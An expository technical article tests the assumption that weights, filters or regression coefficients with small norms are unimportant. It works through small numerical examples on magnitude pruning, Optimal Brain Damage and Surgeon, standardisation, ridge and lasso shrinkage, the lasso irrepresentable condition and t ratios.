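# When a small weight norm means an unimportant feature or channel, and when it does not

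## What the assumption says and what counts as importance

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps whose adjustable numbers, the weights, are set by training on examples. Trained networks usually have more weights than their task needs. Pruning removes some of them, usually by setting them to zero, so that the network uses less memory and runs faster. One of the oldest pruning rules is to remove the smallest weights. This rule assumes that small weights matter little, which is true under certain conditions that deep networks often fail to meet.

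### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, u and v, and two neurons, A and B, between the inputs and the output. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. The function in this case is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero. Let A and B both have incoming weights 1 and −1 and a bias of 0. The output multiplies each neuron's result by an outgoing weight of 1 and adds an output bias of 0:

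y = 1 · ReLU(u − v) + 1 · ReLU(u − v)

For u = 4 and v = 1, each neuron outputs 3 and the network outputs 6. For u = 1 and v = 4, the neurons and the network all output 0. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and a deep network stacks many layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs.

Networks for images mostly use convolution layers. A filter is a block of weights that the layer slides across the image, computing the same weighted sum at every position to produce one output map, called a channel. A filter that takes in 64 channels through 3 × 3 windows has 576 weights. Removing a filter also removes its channel and the weights in the next layer that read that channel, which leaves an ordinary, narrower network. Setting scattered individual weights to zero is less useful, because it speeds up a network only with special software or hardware (Cheng,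 Zhang and Shi, *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning*, 2023).

A norm is a single number that measures the size of a group of weights. The l1 norm is the sum of their absolute values, and the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Neuron A's incoming weights have an l1 norm of 2 and an l2 norm of about 1.41. For a single weight, both norms equal its absolute value, or magnitude. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over examples, and training adjusts the weights to lower it.

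### The assumption and its appeal

Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018) named the assumption in *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*. They observed that much work on pruning assumes that any "smaller-norm parameter or feature plays a less informative role" when the trained model runs. They traced this assumption to linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, where a large coefficient often marks an informative feature and dropping features with small coefficients hardly changes the error. But they wrote that the assumption "is not unconditional". Even in regression, the analyst must first put the predictors on a common scale, and deep learning often does not meet the corresponding condition.

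The argument for filters is more direct. In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) reason that a filter with small weights tends to produce a channel with weak values, which has little effect on later layers. They add up the absolute weights of each filter in a layer, sort the filters by the total, and delete as many as desired, starting with the smallest.

Computing the norm requires no images or labels, only a few additions per filter. Measuring the effect of removal directly takes far more computation. Testing each of 512 filters on 10,000 images means running 5.12 million images through the network. Pruning by norm also gives usable results. Li and colleagues used it to cut the computation of VGG-16, a standard image network, by 34%. After retraining, the network's error on a ten-class image test was 6.60%, compared with 6.75% before pruning. Deleting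 the filters with the smallest norms worked better than deleting random filters or those with the largest norms. The norm was still a widely adopted criterion, according to *Loss-Aware Automatic Selection of Structured Pruning Criteria for Deep Neural Network Acceleration* (2025), though researchers had no generally accepted rule for ranking filters.

Researchers have doubted the rule almost since pruning began. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla wanted to improve on the approximation that "magnitude equals saliency", where saliency is an estimate of how much deleting a weight would raise the loss. On their network for reading handwritten digits, deleting the smallest weights raised the loss much more than deleting the same number of weights with the lowest estimated saliency. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* calls removal by magnitude "naively plausible" but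 warns that "small weights can be necessary for low error". In *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022) note that magnitude is a poor proxy for relevance, yet pruning by magnitude remains hard to beat. Both can be true because people use "importance" for several different quantities.

### Three questions about removal

In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky define the importance of a unit as the network's error without it minus the error with it. This number is negative if removing the unit lowers the error. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) note that trained networks contain neurons whose removal lowers the loss. They square the change in loss, so a neuron whose removal lowers it a lot also counts as important.

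Neither definition specifies what else changes when an engineer removes the part. The engineer may keep everything else fixed, remove many parts at once, or retrain after the removal so that the remaining weights can compensate. In the two-neuron network, the importance of a part is different in each case. Suppose the training examples are (u, v) = (2, 1), with correct output 2, and (4, 1), with correct output 6. The network gets both right, and the loss is the mean squared error.

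| Removed | Loss, rest fixed | Loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A alone, or B alone | 5 | 0 |
| A and B | 20 | 4 |

Without A, the outputs drop to 1 and 3, and the loss rises to 5. Without either neuron, the outputs are zero and the loss is 20, twice the sum of the increases from removing each neuron alone. If only A is removed and training resumes, B's outgoing weight can grow from 1 to 2, which brings the loss back to 0. Either neuron is therefore dispensable if training resumes, but the pair is not, because with both gone training can only change the output bias. The lowest loss it can then reach is 4, with a constant output of 4. A's norm before removal is 1.41 in every row of the table, so it cannot measure all these changes in loss.

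Srinivas and Babu (2015), in *Data-free Parameter Pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, prove the general version. When two neurons have identical incoming weights, removing one leaves the output unchanged if its outgoing weight is added to the other's. They call adding the weight "surgery", and their method failed completely without it on a small spam-detection network.

A neuron's importance also depends on the choice of loss. If a user of the small network only wants to know whether the output exceeds 0.5, and the right answer is yes for both examples, then removing either neuron alone leaves both answers correct, even without retraining. Removing both neurons makes both answers wrong.

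The three questions also have different answers in real networks. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) compares filter norms with the damage from removing a single channel while the rest stay fixed, across 130,400 channel records from three networks. Within a layer, the norm alone explained about 2.5% of the variation in damage. The paper's own pair of information measures explained only 3.8%, so norms are not the only measures that predict this damage poorly.

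The effect of removing many parts together also depends on how they interact. Le Cun and colleagues predicted the joint increase in loss by adding up the separate increases. On a network of 2,578 free parameters, the prediction was good for about the first 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the parameters, and then the real loss diverged from it. Molchanov and colleagues found something similar in a layer of 16 filters, where they could test every possible subset. For small numbers of filters, the best subset was not significantly better than the one they got by repeatedly removing the single filter whose removal increased the loss least. Testing every subset is impractical for most layers. There are 12,870 ways to remove 8 filters out of 16, and about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to remove 32 out of 64. Yu and colleagues conclude that whether to remove a weight should depend on which other weights are removed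 with it.

Retraining after removal changes measured importance the most. Le Cun and colleagues deleted about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, with almost no change in performance after retraining. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, tested whether the loss just after removal predicts accuracy after retraining. They repeatedly removed a randomly chosen half of the filters in each layer of several image networks. They then compared the rankings by loss and by accuracy using Kendall's coefficient, which is 0 for unrelated rankings, 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for perfect reversal. The coefficient was 0.02 for ResNet56, 0.01 for VGG19 and 0.19 for ResNet18. For VGG19, 71% of the sampled choices were more accurate after retraining than the one with the lowest loss before retraining. A clear relation appeared only in a toy network under light pruning.

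This partly explains why magnitude competes so well with better-founded estimates of the damage from removal. If retraining nearly erases the differences those estimates capture, a more accurate estimate gains little. Feng and colleagues add that these estimates beat magnitude when no retraining follows. So when a paper reports that a network lost its smallest filters and regained its accuracy after retraining, the result shows only that the remaining network could learn to do without them. Those filters may still have been contributing a lot before they were removed.

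Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, studied both how much accuracy depended on individual weights and whether retraining could make up for their loss. The tenth of weights with the largest magnitudes shared at most about 25% of its members with the tenth that mattered most for accuracy, compared with 10% by chance. They then grouped the weights of two ResNets into tenths by magnitude, deleted one tenth at a time and retrained. On the ten-class test, accuracy recovered after the deletion of any tenth except the largest. The largest weights were therefore the ones the networks could not replace, but below the top tenth, magnitude made little lasting difference. The overlap result is weaker evidence than the retraining result because deleting one weight from a large network barely changes its accuracy,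 which makes the ranking noisy.

### Zero, small, and where to draw the line

This disagreement disappears when a weight is exactly zero. The weight's product with any input is zero, so deleting it, alone or together with other zero weights, changes nothing and requires no retraining. If all the incoming weights of a neuron or filter are zero, its bias may still send a constant to the next layer, and the engineer has to add that constant's effect to the next layer's biases before deleting the neuron or filter.

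None of this applies to a weight that is merely small. The effect of a weight of 0.01 depends on the signal it multiplies and on what later layers do with the product. If the signal is 1,000, the product is 10. A large weight can also have little effect, and Mozer and Smolensky list several ways this happens: the effects of a unit's connections may cancel, the neurons it feeds may be in a range where their output barely changes with their input, or the weights after those neurons may be small.

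Ordinary training seldom produces exact zeros, so most pruning methods use thresholding, which sets every weight or filter below some cut-off to zero. *Convolution-Weight-Distribution Assumption* (2020) gives two contrasting examples. If the filters of a layer have norms of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.01, the last is clearly the least important under the assumption. If the norms are 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92, one filter is still the smallest, but the norms are so close that its rank means almost nothing.

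Ye and colleagues ask whether a network still computes approximately the same function after weights below a threshold are set to zero, and what conditions guarantee that it does. A good answer gives a bound on the change in the output, or at least a measurement of it. Accuracy after retraining doesn't answer either question, because retraining produces a new function.

Their other question is how to set thresholds across layers. An engineer would rather prune layers that add little to the result but use a lot of computation than layers that are critical and use little. A single threshold doesn't account for this difference. If every weight in one layer is below 0.1 while the other layers have larger weights, a threshold of 0.1 deletes the whole layer, and in a plain chain of layers nothing from the input then reaches the output.

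### Why "nonconvex" matters for reading a norm

Ye and colleagues say that the scaling condition often fails in "nonconvex learning". A loss is convex if, for any two settings of the weights, the setting halfway between them has a loss no higher than the average of the two. A neural network's loss can easily fail to be convex. If neuron B has incoming weights −1 and 1, and A stays as it was, the small network computes the absolute difference |u − v|. It still does if A and B exchange weights. Halfway between these two settings, every incoming weight is 0, and so is every output. If |u − v| is the right answer, the loss is higher at the halfway setting than at either of the other two, so it is not convex.

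*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) calls two networks functionally equivalent when they give the same output for every input in the domain under study. Exchanging two neurons doesn't affect a ranking by norm, because each neuron keeps its norm, but rescaling a neuron can. Multiplying A's incoming weights by 0.01 and its outgoing weight by 100 reduces A's incoming norm from 1.41 to 0.014 but leaves the output the same for every input. A ranking by incoming norm would then put A far below B. Ye and colleagues base one of their main objections on this kind of rescaling.

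Training can also reach weights that compute different functions with nearly the same loss. In all these cases, a norm describes the particular weights that training reached, and drawing a conclusion about the function requires further argument. Least-squares linear regression requires less, because its loss is convex and has exactly one best set of coefficients as long as no predictor is a linear combination of the others.

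## Reading coefficient size in linear regression

Linear regression predicts an output y by multiplying each input, called a predictor, by a coefficient and adding up the products and a constant:

prediction = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the predictions and the observed values of y. A coefficient has the same role here as a weight in a network, but the increase in squared error from removing one has an exact formula. The formula depends on whether the analyst keeps the other coefficients fixed or refits them.

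### The two removal costs

Suppose the analyst has subtracted each predictor's average from its values, so every predictor has a mean of zero. Let xⱼ be the list of predictor j's values across the observations, and e the list of errors left after fitting. At the least-squares solution, the products of the errors with any predictor's values add up to zero. If they did not, a small change in that predictor's coefficient would lower the squared error.

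Dropping predictor j and keeping everything else fixed takes bⱼxⱼ out of the predictions, so the errors become e + bⱼxⱼ. The square of this sum has three terms: e², 2bⱼexⱼ and bⱼ²xⱼ². Over all observations, the middle term adds up to zero. The squared error therefore rises by

bⱼ² × (squared length of xⱼ)

where the squared length of a list is the sum of its squared values. Divided by the number of observations, it is the predictor's variance.

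Refitting lowers this cost if the other predictors can stand in for part of xⱼ. To see how much they can replace, regress xⱼ on the other predictors and let zⱼ be the part they fail to predict. A change in their coefficients makes up for everything except zⱼ, so the refitted model loses only bⱼzⱼ. The squared error rises by

bⱼ² × (squared length of zⱼ) = bⱼ² ÷ (j-th diagonal entry of the inverse of X′X)

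Here X is the data table, with one column per predictor, and X′X holds the sums of products between every pair of columns. The textbook chapter *Least squares regression* proves both formulas. Optimal Brain Surgeon, a pruning method from the 1990s, generalises the refitting formula to neural networks. Wanda, a method for language models, applies the no-refitting formula to single weights.

Both formulas multiply bⱼ² by a quantity that can differ between predictors, so a coefficient's size always matters but isn't the only factor. If all predictors have the same variance, ranking them by coefficient size exactly matches ranking them by the error increase from removal without refitting, even when they are correlated. If they are also uncorrelated, zⱼ equals xⱼ, refitting changes nothing, and the error increases from removing several predictors add up. Coefficient size ranks every removal correctly,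 whatever the coefficients, if and only if the predictors have equal variances and zero correlations. This covers removing one predictor or several, with or without refitting.

### Changing the units

In *Magnitude and Uncertainty Pruning Criterion for Neural Networks*, Ko, Oehmcke and Gieseke (2019) describe a model with two inputs whose coefficients are 10 and 0.1. The first input looks a hundred times as important as the second. If we divide the second input by 1,000, for instance by recording it in kilometres instead of metres, its coefficient must rise to 100 to give the same predictions. The second input then looks ten times as important as the first.

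Switching the second input from metres to kilometres doesn't change how much the error rises when either input is removed, because the input's squared coefficient grows by a factor of a million and the sum of its squared values shrinks by the same factor. To find out which input matters more, the analyst needs to know how much each one varies. Suppose the two are uncorrelated, and the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second a standard deviation of 200 metres. A change of one standard deviation then moves the prediction by 10 for the first input and by 20 for the second. Removing the first raises the mean squared error by 100, and removing the second raises it by 400. The second input therefore matters more, although its coefficient in metres is only 0.1, compared with 10 for the first.

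Standardisation removes the dependence on units by subtracting each predictor's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the example, the coefficients become 10 and 20. The square of a standardised coefficient equals the increase in mean squared error from dropping that predictor without refitting. This equality depends on subtracting the mean. If a predictor has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 1, dropping it without adjusting the constant b₀ shifts the average prediction by 50 times the coefficient, which is much larger than the effect of the predictor's variation.

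### Correlated predictors

Standardised coefficients can still mislead if the analyst refits the model after removing a predictor. For example, three standardised predictors x₁, x₂ and x₃ could have coefficients 1, 0.5 and 0.3, where x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.99 and x₃ is uncorrelated with both.

| Dropped | Coefficient | Cost per observation, rest fixed | Cost per observation, refitted |
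|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.0199 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0050 |
| x₃ | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 and 0.5 | 2.24 | 2.24 |

Without refitting, dropping a predictor with a larger coefficient raises the error more, so x₁ matters most. Refitting after dropping x₁ raises the coefficient of x₂ from 0.5 to 1.49, so the model loses only the part of x₁ that x₂ cannot predict, which has variance 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199. No other predictor can replace x₃, so dropping it raises the error by 0.09 with or without refitting. With refitting, that is the largest increase from dropping any single predictor. x₃ matters more than x₁ in this case once the correlation between x₁ and x₂ exceeds about 0.954.

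As with neurons A and B in the small network, removing either x₁ or x₂ adds little error if the model is then refitted. Removing both adds more error even after refitting, because x₃ cannot replace them.

Real data can produce more extreme cases. *Least squares regression* fits US investment from 2000 to 2014 to a time trend and real GDP, which have a correlation of 0.96. GDP has a coefficient of 0.005 when it is the only predictor and 0.108, about twenty times as much, when the trend is included. The trend's coefficient is −0.180. By the formulas above, dropping GDP without refitting adds 9.25 to the squared error, although the total variation in investment over those years is only 0.96. The increase is this large because the two predictors' contributions largely cancel, so deleting one leaves nothing to offset the other. With refitting, the increase is only 0.74. Dropping the trend without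 refitting adds 9.09, slightly less than dropping GDP, despite the trend's larger coefficient, because GDP varies more.

Two common measures of importance differ in the same way. Permutation importance shuffles one predictor's values among the observations without refitting the model. In a linear model with standardised predictors, this raises the average squared error by about 2bⱼ². LOCO ("leave out covariates") drops the predictor and refits the model. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) shows that permutation importance follows coefficient size even for a highly correlated predictor, while LOCO gives that predictor relatively low importance. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) reports simulations in which measures that refit the model gave two predictors less importance as they became more correlated,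 while measures that only shuffled did not.

LOCO can miss a strong predictor when another predictor is correlated with it. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) considers a linear model with two correlated predictors, only one of which affects the output, and finds that LOCO can rate neither as important. By the refitting formula, the increase in error from dropping the useful predictor falls towards zero as the correlation approaches 1, and dropping the other predictor does not increase the error at any correlation.

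According to *Feature Importance* (2023), variable importance has no ground truth, and correlation makes LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out) hard to interpret. Choosing a measure is easier for an engineer pruning a model, who knows whether it will be refitted. Standardised coefficients give the right ranking for single removals without refitting. If the model will be refitted, the engineer also has to consider how well the remaining predictors can replace the removed one.

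### What ridge and lasso do to coefficients

Many regressions add a penalty on large coefficients to the squared error, which makes the fit less sensitive to noise. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared coefficients, multiplied by a constant λ that sets the strength of the penalty. Its counterpart in neural networks is weight decay. If the predictors are uncorrelated, ridge multiplies each least-squares coefficient by

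L ÷ (L + λ)

where L is the squared length of the predictor. A predictor with low variance has a small L, so ridge shrinks its coefficient more, as Ye and colleagues point out in their case for normalising predictors first. Such a predictor needs a large coefficient to have any effect on the output, and the penalty depends on the coefficient alone.

Under ridge, units affect the predictions too. For the earlier inputs with coefficients 10 and 0.1, with 100 observations and λ = 100, ridge halves the first coefficient to 5. If the second input is in metres, L is 4,000,000 and its coefficient stays at almost exactly 0.1. If it is in kilometres, L is 4 and ridge cuts its coefficient from 100 to 3.8. In both cases the second input has the smaller coefficient, although it has the larger effect in the unpenalised model. After standardisation, ridge halves both coefficients, to 5 and 10, so the second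 input correctly has the larger one.

When predictors are correlated, ridge most strongly shrinks the combinations of predictors that vary little in the data. In the three-predictor example, x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, so their difference hardly varies. Setting λ to one tenth of the number of observations changes the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ from 1 and 0.5 to 0.74 and 0.69. Ridge thus spreads a shared signal over the predictors that carry it. If ten identical predictors together have an effect of 1, each gets a coefficient of about 0.1. Deleting all ten because their coefficients are small removes the whole signal.

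The lasso penalises the sum of absolute coefficients instead. Its effect is easiest to see with an orthonormal design, where the predictors are uncorrelated and each has length 1. If the lasso minimises half the squared error plus λ times the sum of absolute coefficients, it moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ, and sets those no larger than λ in absolute value to exactly zero. This is called soft-thresholding. With λ = 0.5, coefficients of 2, 0.8 and −0.3 become 1.5, 0.3 and 0. A ridge penalty with λ = 0.5 turns them into 1.33, 0.53 and −0.2. Ridge produces no zeros because the pull of a squared penalty fades as the coefficient shrinks, whereas the pull of the lasso penalty stays constant.

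Ye and colleagues describe the lasso as zeroing coefficients that are already small under least squares. For an orthonormal design, this description is exact and the smaller-norm-less-informative assumption holds completely. Removing a predictor from such a design adds bⱼ² to the squared error, so the lasso prunes well, deleting exactly the predictors whose removal would add no more than λ².

Other designs need more care, starting with how the predictors are scaled. In *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, Larsson and Wallin (2025) fitted the lasso to four datasets after standardising the predictors, and again after dividing each predictor by its largest absolute value. On one dataset, the five predictors with the largest coefficients under standardisation all had coefficients of zero under the other scaling.

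Larsson and Wallin are mainly concerned with binary predictors, which take only the values 0 and 1 and whose variance depends on how often they are 1. Suppose a binary predictor has a true coefficient of 1 and is uncorrelated with the other predictors. The data are noiseless, with 100 observations, and the lasso is fitted with λ = 20 after standardising the predictor. By their formula, the estimated coefficient on the original scale is 0.6 if the predictor is 1 in half of the observations, and 0 if it is 1 in only one. Dividing the predictor by its variance instead of its standard deviation removes this difference but makes the estimates noisier.

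Deleting the rare predictor is reasonable if only average error matters. This adds 0.99 to the squared error, whereas deleting the balanced predictor adds 25. But the prediction changes by almost a full unit for the one observation in which the rare predictor is 1. If that observation is a case of a rare disease or a machine fault, the average hides the error the user most needs to know about.

### When the lasso selects the right predictors

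The lasso selects the right predictors if it sets a coefficient to zero exactly when its true value is zero. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, proved that whether it does this, given enough data, depends almost entirely on what they call the irrepresentable condition.

To check it, regress an irrelevant predictor on all the relevant ones. Keep each resulting coefficient as it is if the relevant predictor has a positive true effect on y, and flip its sign if the effect is negative. Then add them up. The absolute value of the sum must be below 1 for every irrelevant predictor. In matrix form, with C₁₁ for the covariances among the relevant predictors and C₂₁ for those between irrelevant and relevant ones, the condition is

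|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1

where β₁ holds the true coefficients of the relevant predictors and the inequality applies to each entry. For a reliable guarantee, the entries must stay below 1 by some fixed margin as the data grow.

Zhao and Yu give a case with three predictors in which the condition fails. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent with variance 1, and let

x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓ × noise

which also has variance 1. The output is 2x₁ + 3x₂ plus separate noise, so x₃ is irrelevant once x₁ and x₂ are in the model. The sum is ⅔ + ⅔ = 4/3, which is above 1. In a simulation with 1,000 observations, the lasso picked x₃ first as Zhao and Yu relaxed the penalty, and never returned its coefficient to zero.

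The penalty favours x₃ because one unit of it replaces two thirds of a unit each of x₁ and x₂, which reduces the sum of absolute coefficients from 4/3 to 1 and adds only a little noise. With unlimited data and a penalty of 0.5 per observation, solving the lasso equations gives coefficients of 0.5 for x₁, 1.5 for x₂ and 1.5 for x₃. The irrelevant predictor x₃ therefore has three times the coefficient of the relevant predictor x₁. Standardisation does not help because all three predictors already have the same variance.

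If the true coefficients are −2 and 3 instead, the sum is −⅔ + ⅔ = 0 and the condition holds. The same penalty now gives −1.5, 2.5 and 0, which is the right selection. Both cases have the same predictors and correlations, so an analyst cannot tell from the correlations alone whether the lasso will select correctly, unless they are low enough to satisfy the condition for every combination of signs.

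Zhao and Yu show that, with q relevant predictors and all predictors standardised, the condition holds if every correlation stays below 1/(2q − 1) by a fixed margin. This limit is 0.33 for two relevant predictors and about 0.05 for ten. They also tested the condition on random correlation matrices. When half the predictors were relevant, it held in 33.8% of draws with 8 predictors, 1.3% with 32, and none of 1,000 with 64. It held more often when fewer were relevant, such as in 68.6% of draws with 8 relevant predictors out of 64. Random matrices are only a rough guide to real data, but *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) also states that highly correlated variables can easily violate the condition.

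One remedy is to transform the predictors so they are no longer correlated. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) shows that this satisfies the condition if no predictor is a linear combination of the others and the method processes each relevant predictor before the irrelevant ones correlated with it. To get the order right, the analyst already needs a fairly good idea of which predictors are relevant.

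Zhao and Yu note that, for a fixed number of predictors, least squares followed by a suitable cut-off on coefficient size always finds the right set with enough data, because the estimates of the zero coefficients shrink towards zero as data accumulate. In their large-sample simulations, the lasso selected predictors no better than this method. The lasso appeared to have an advantage in small samples, and it also works with more predictors than observations, where least squares has no unique solution. So coefficient size can reveal which true coefficients are zero even if the predictors are correlated, but this does not mean that size ranks the nonzero ones by importance.

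### Comparing a coefficient with its standard error

A coefficient estimated from limited data may be large by chance. Its standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary between samples. The t ratio is the coefficient divided by its standard error, and statisticians often treat an absolute value above about 2 as evidence that the true coefficient is not zero.

The t ratio also brings back the refitting cost. The squared standard error equals the estimated noise variance times the j-th diagonal entry of the inverse of X′X, so

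t² = (cost of dropping predictor j and refitting) ÷ (estimated noise variance)

The noise variance is the same for every predictor in the model, so ranking predictors by absolute t ratio ranks them exactly by how much the squared error rises when each is dropped and the model is refitted. This holds whatever their units or correlations. In a fuller version of the investment model, which adds an interest rate and inflation, the trend has a coefficient of −0.161 and a t ratio of −3.42. GDP's coefficient is smaller in magnitude, at 0.099, but its t ratio is larger, at 4.12. Dropping GDP and refitting adds 0.35 to the squared error, while dropping the trend adds 0.24.

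A low t ratio doesn't show that a predictor has no effect. As *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) explains, correlation between predictors doesn't change the value of a regression coefficient but widens its confidence interval. In the three-predictor example with 100 observations and a noise variance of 1, the standard error is about 0.71 for x₁ and x₂, compared with 0.1 for x₃. The t ratios of x₁ and x₂ are 1.4 and 0.7, both below 2, but removing the pair increases the mean squared error 25 times as much as removing x₃ does.

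A small effect can also be real. With a million observations, a noise variance of 1 and uncorrelated standardised predictors, a coefficient of 0.01 has a standard error of 0.001 and a t ratio of 10. Although the effect is almost certainly not zero, dropping the predictor raises the average squared error by only 0.0001. Someone who wants a smaller model can delete it, but someone studying what influences y should keep it. The lasso may miss such effects even if the irrepresentable condition holds. That condition keeps irrelevant predictors out, but *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) notes that selecting all the relevant ones also requires their true coefficients to exceed a minimum size.

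Ko and colleagues carry this idea over to neural networks. Their magnitude-and-uncertainty criterion scores each weight as

|weight| ÷ (c + uncertainty)

and prunes the weights with the lowest scores. If the constant c is very large, the ranking is the same as by magnitude. If c is zero and the uncertainty is a proper standard error, the score is the absolute t ratio. Ko and colleagues call the criterion scale-invariant. For a change in the units of a single input this is exact only if c is zero, because the weight and its uncertainty change with the units and c does not change in proportion.

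Standard errors are hard to obtain for a neural network. Ko and colleagues tried the usual formulas on a network with 9,660 parameters, but they usually could not invert the matrices, and a workaround almost always produced negative variances. They used two substitutes instead. One is how much each weight varies across 100 training runs on resampled data. The other, which requires less computation, is the standard deviation of each weight over the last 200 updates of a single training run.

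Ko and colleagues compared the version that needs less computation with plain magnitude on four image tasks, pruning the fully connected layers to various levels and then retraining. That version gave better accuracy in 33 of 39 comparisons, but many of the differences were small, and they chose its constant by experiment for each task, an advantage that plain magnitude did not have. The recorded fluctuations also depend on training details such as step size, so they are not standard errors in the regression sense. In a linear model, the squared t ratio equals the increase in the sum of squared errors after dropping a variable and refitting, divided by the noise variance. No such identity links these scores to the increase in a network's loss when a weight is removed.

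## Estimating what removal costs in a nonlinear network

In linear regression, the increase in squared error from removing a feature can be calculated exactly because the error is a quadratic function of the coefficients. A neural network's loss is not quadratic in its weights, but a quadratic function often approximates it well close to the trained weights. Many estimates of importance start from this approximation.

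### Expanding the loss around the trained weights

Suppose each weight wᵢ changes by a small amount δᵢ. A Taylor expansion writes the change in loss as

change in loss = Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ + terms with three or more δs

where the third sum runs over all pairs of different weights. The gradient gᵢ is the slope of the loss as weight i alone changes. The curvature hᵢᵢ is the rate at which that slope itself changes. The interaction hᵢⱼ measures how much the slope for weight i changes when weight j moves. The table of all the h values is the Hessian, H.

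Deleting only weight i means setting δᵢ to −wᵢ and every other δ to zero. To second order, this gives

cost of deleting weight i ≈ −gᵢwᵢ + ½hᵢᵢwᵢ²

In a fitted least-squares regression, the gradient is zero, half the curvature is the predictor's squared length, and there are no higher-order terms. The formula then gives the exact increase in squared error from dropping a predictor without refitting.

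### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun and colleagues made three simplifying assumptions. They took training to have reached a minimum, where the gradient is zero. They treated the loss as nearly quadratic, which removes the higher terms, and they ignored interactions, so that the costs of several deletions simply add up. The saliency of a weight is then

½hᵢᵢwᵢ²

Ignoring interactions between weights made the calculation feasible. The network's full Hessian had about 6.5 million entries, but computing only each weight's own curvature takes about as much work as computing the gradient.

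Their formula for the curvature also shows why a small weight can matter. On each training example, the curvature for a single connection is the squared signal that the weight multiplies, times the loss's curvature with respect to the receiving neuron's total input. A strong signal or high curvature at the receiving neuron can therefore give a small weight a high saliency.

If all curvatures are equal, this saliency ranks weights by magnitude. But a weight with half the magnitude of another has the higher saliency if its curvature is more than four times as high.

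### Optimal Brain Surgeon

In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork kept the interactions between weights and let the other weights change to compensate for the deletion. To delete weight q, they looked for the changes δ that raise the loss least while bringing w_q to zero, minimising ½δ′Hδ subject to δ_q = −w_q.

A Lagrange multiplier μ builds the constraint into the minimisation. Setting the derivative to zero gives Hδ = −μe_q, where e_q is a list with a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. Therefore

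δ = −μH⁻¹e_q

The constraint requires μ to equal w_q ÷ [H⁻¹]_qq, where [H⁻¹]_qq is the q-th diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian. Substituting δ back into ½δ′Hδ gives the saliency:

w_q² ÷ (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

This is the network version of the increase in error after removing a feature from a regression and refitting the others. The list δ also contains the new values of the other weights, so the method adjusts them without further training.

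The saliency ranks weights by magnitude if all the diagonal entries of the inverse Hessian are equal. This happens most simply when the curvatures are equal and the weights do not interact, which Hassibi and Stork identify as the assumption behind pruning by magnitude. When weights interact, equal curvatures do not guarantee this ranking. As with Optimal Brain Damage, the gradient must also be zero.

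Ranking weights by magnitude can give the wrong order even when there are only two. Suppose the last layer of a network computes w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ from the outputs a₁ and a₂ of two neurons, and training has reached a minimum at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5. If the loss is half the mean squared error, the curvature for each weight is the mean square of the output it multiplies. Let the mean square be 1 for a₁ and 40 for a₂, and the mean of a₁a₂ be 6. The diagonal entries of the inverse Hessian are then 10 and 0.25.

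| Deleted | Magnitude | Cost, other weight fixed | Cost, other weight adjusted | New value of other weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| w₂ | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |

The third column is the Optimal Brain Damage saliency and the fourth the Optimal Brain Surgeon saliency. Both methods would delete w₁, although it is four times as large as w₂. Deleting w₂ would increase the loss two and a half times as much, with or without the adjustment. These increases are exact because the loss is quadratic in the last layer's weights. The two methods always produce the same ranking with two weights, but they can disagree with three or more.

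### The early comparisons with magnitude

Le Cun and colleagues trained a digit-reading network with about 100,000 connections on roughly 9,300 examples. Deleting weights by magnitude worked less well than deleting them by saliency, but random deletion did so badly that its curve would not fit on the same graph. Magnitude was therefore informative about which weights mattered in this network, though less so than saliency.

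They also used the saliencies to redesign an earlier network with 10,000 parameters. To their surprise, several large groups of parameters were expendable, and they could remove the whole second-to-last layer, which halved the number of parameters. The squared error rose tenfold on the training examples and by 50% on the test examples, but the network misclassified fewer test digits, so importance again depended on the choice of loss.

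Hassibi and Stork compared all three methods on a network with nine weights that had learned XOR, a logic function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Each method deleted a different weight. Optimal Brain Surgeon's adjustment brought the error back to zero, but even retraining could not do so after either of the other two deletions. When they repeated the test from other starting weights, magnitude and Optimal Brain Damage sometimes picked a correct weight to delete, while Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time. A network this small has almost no spare weights, so one wrong deletion can leave it unable to compute XOR, whereas in a large network other weights can often compensate.

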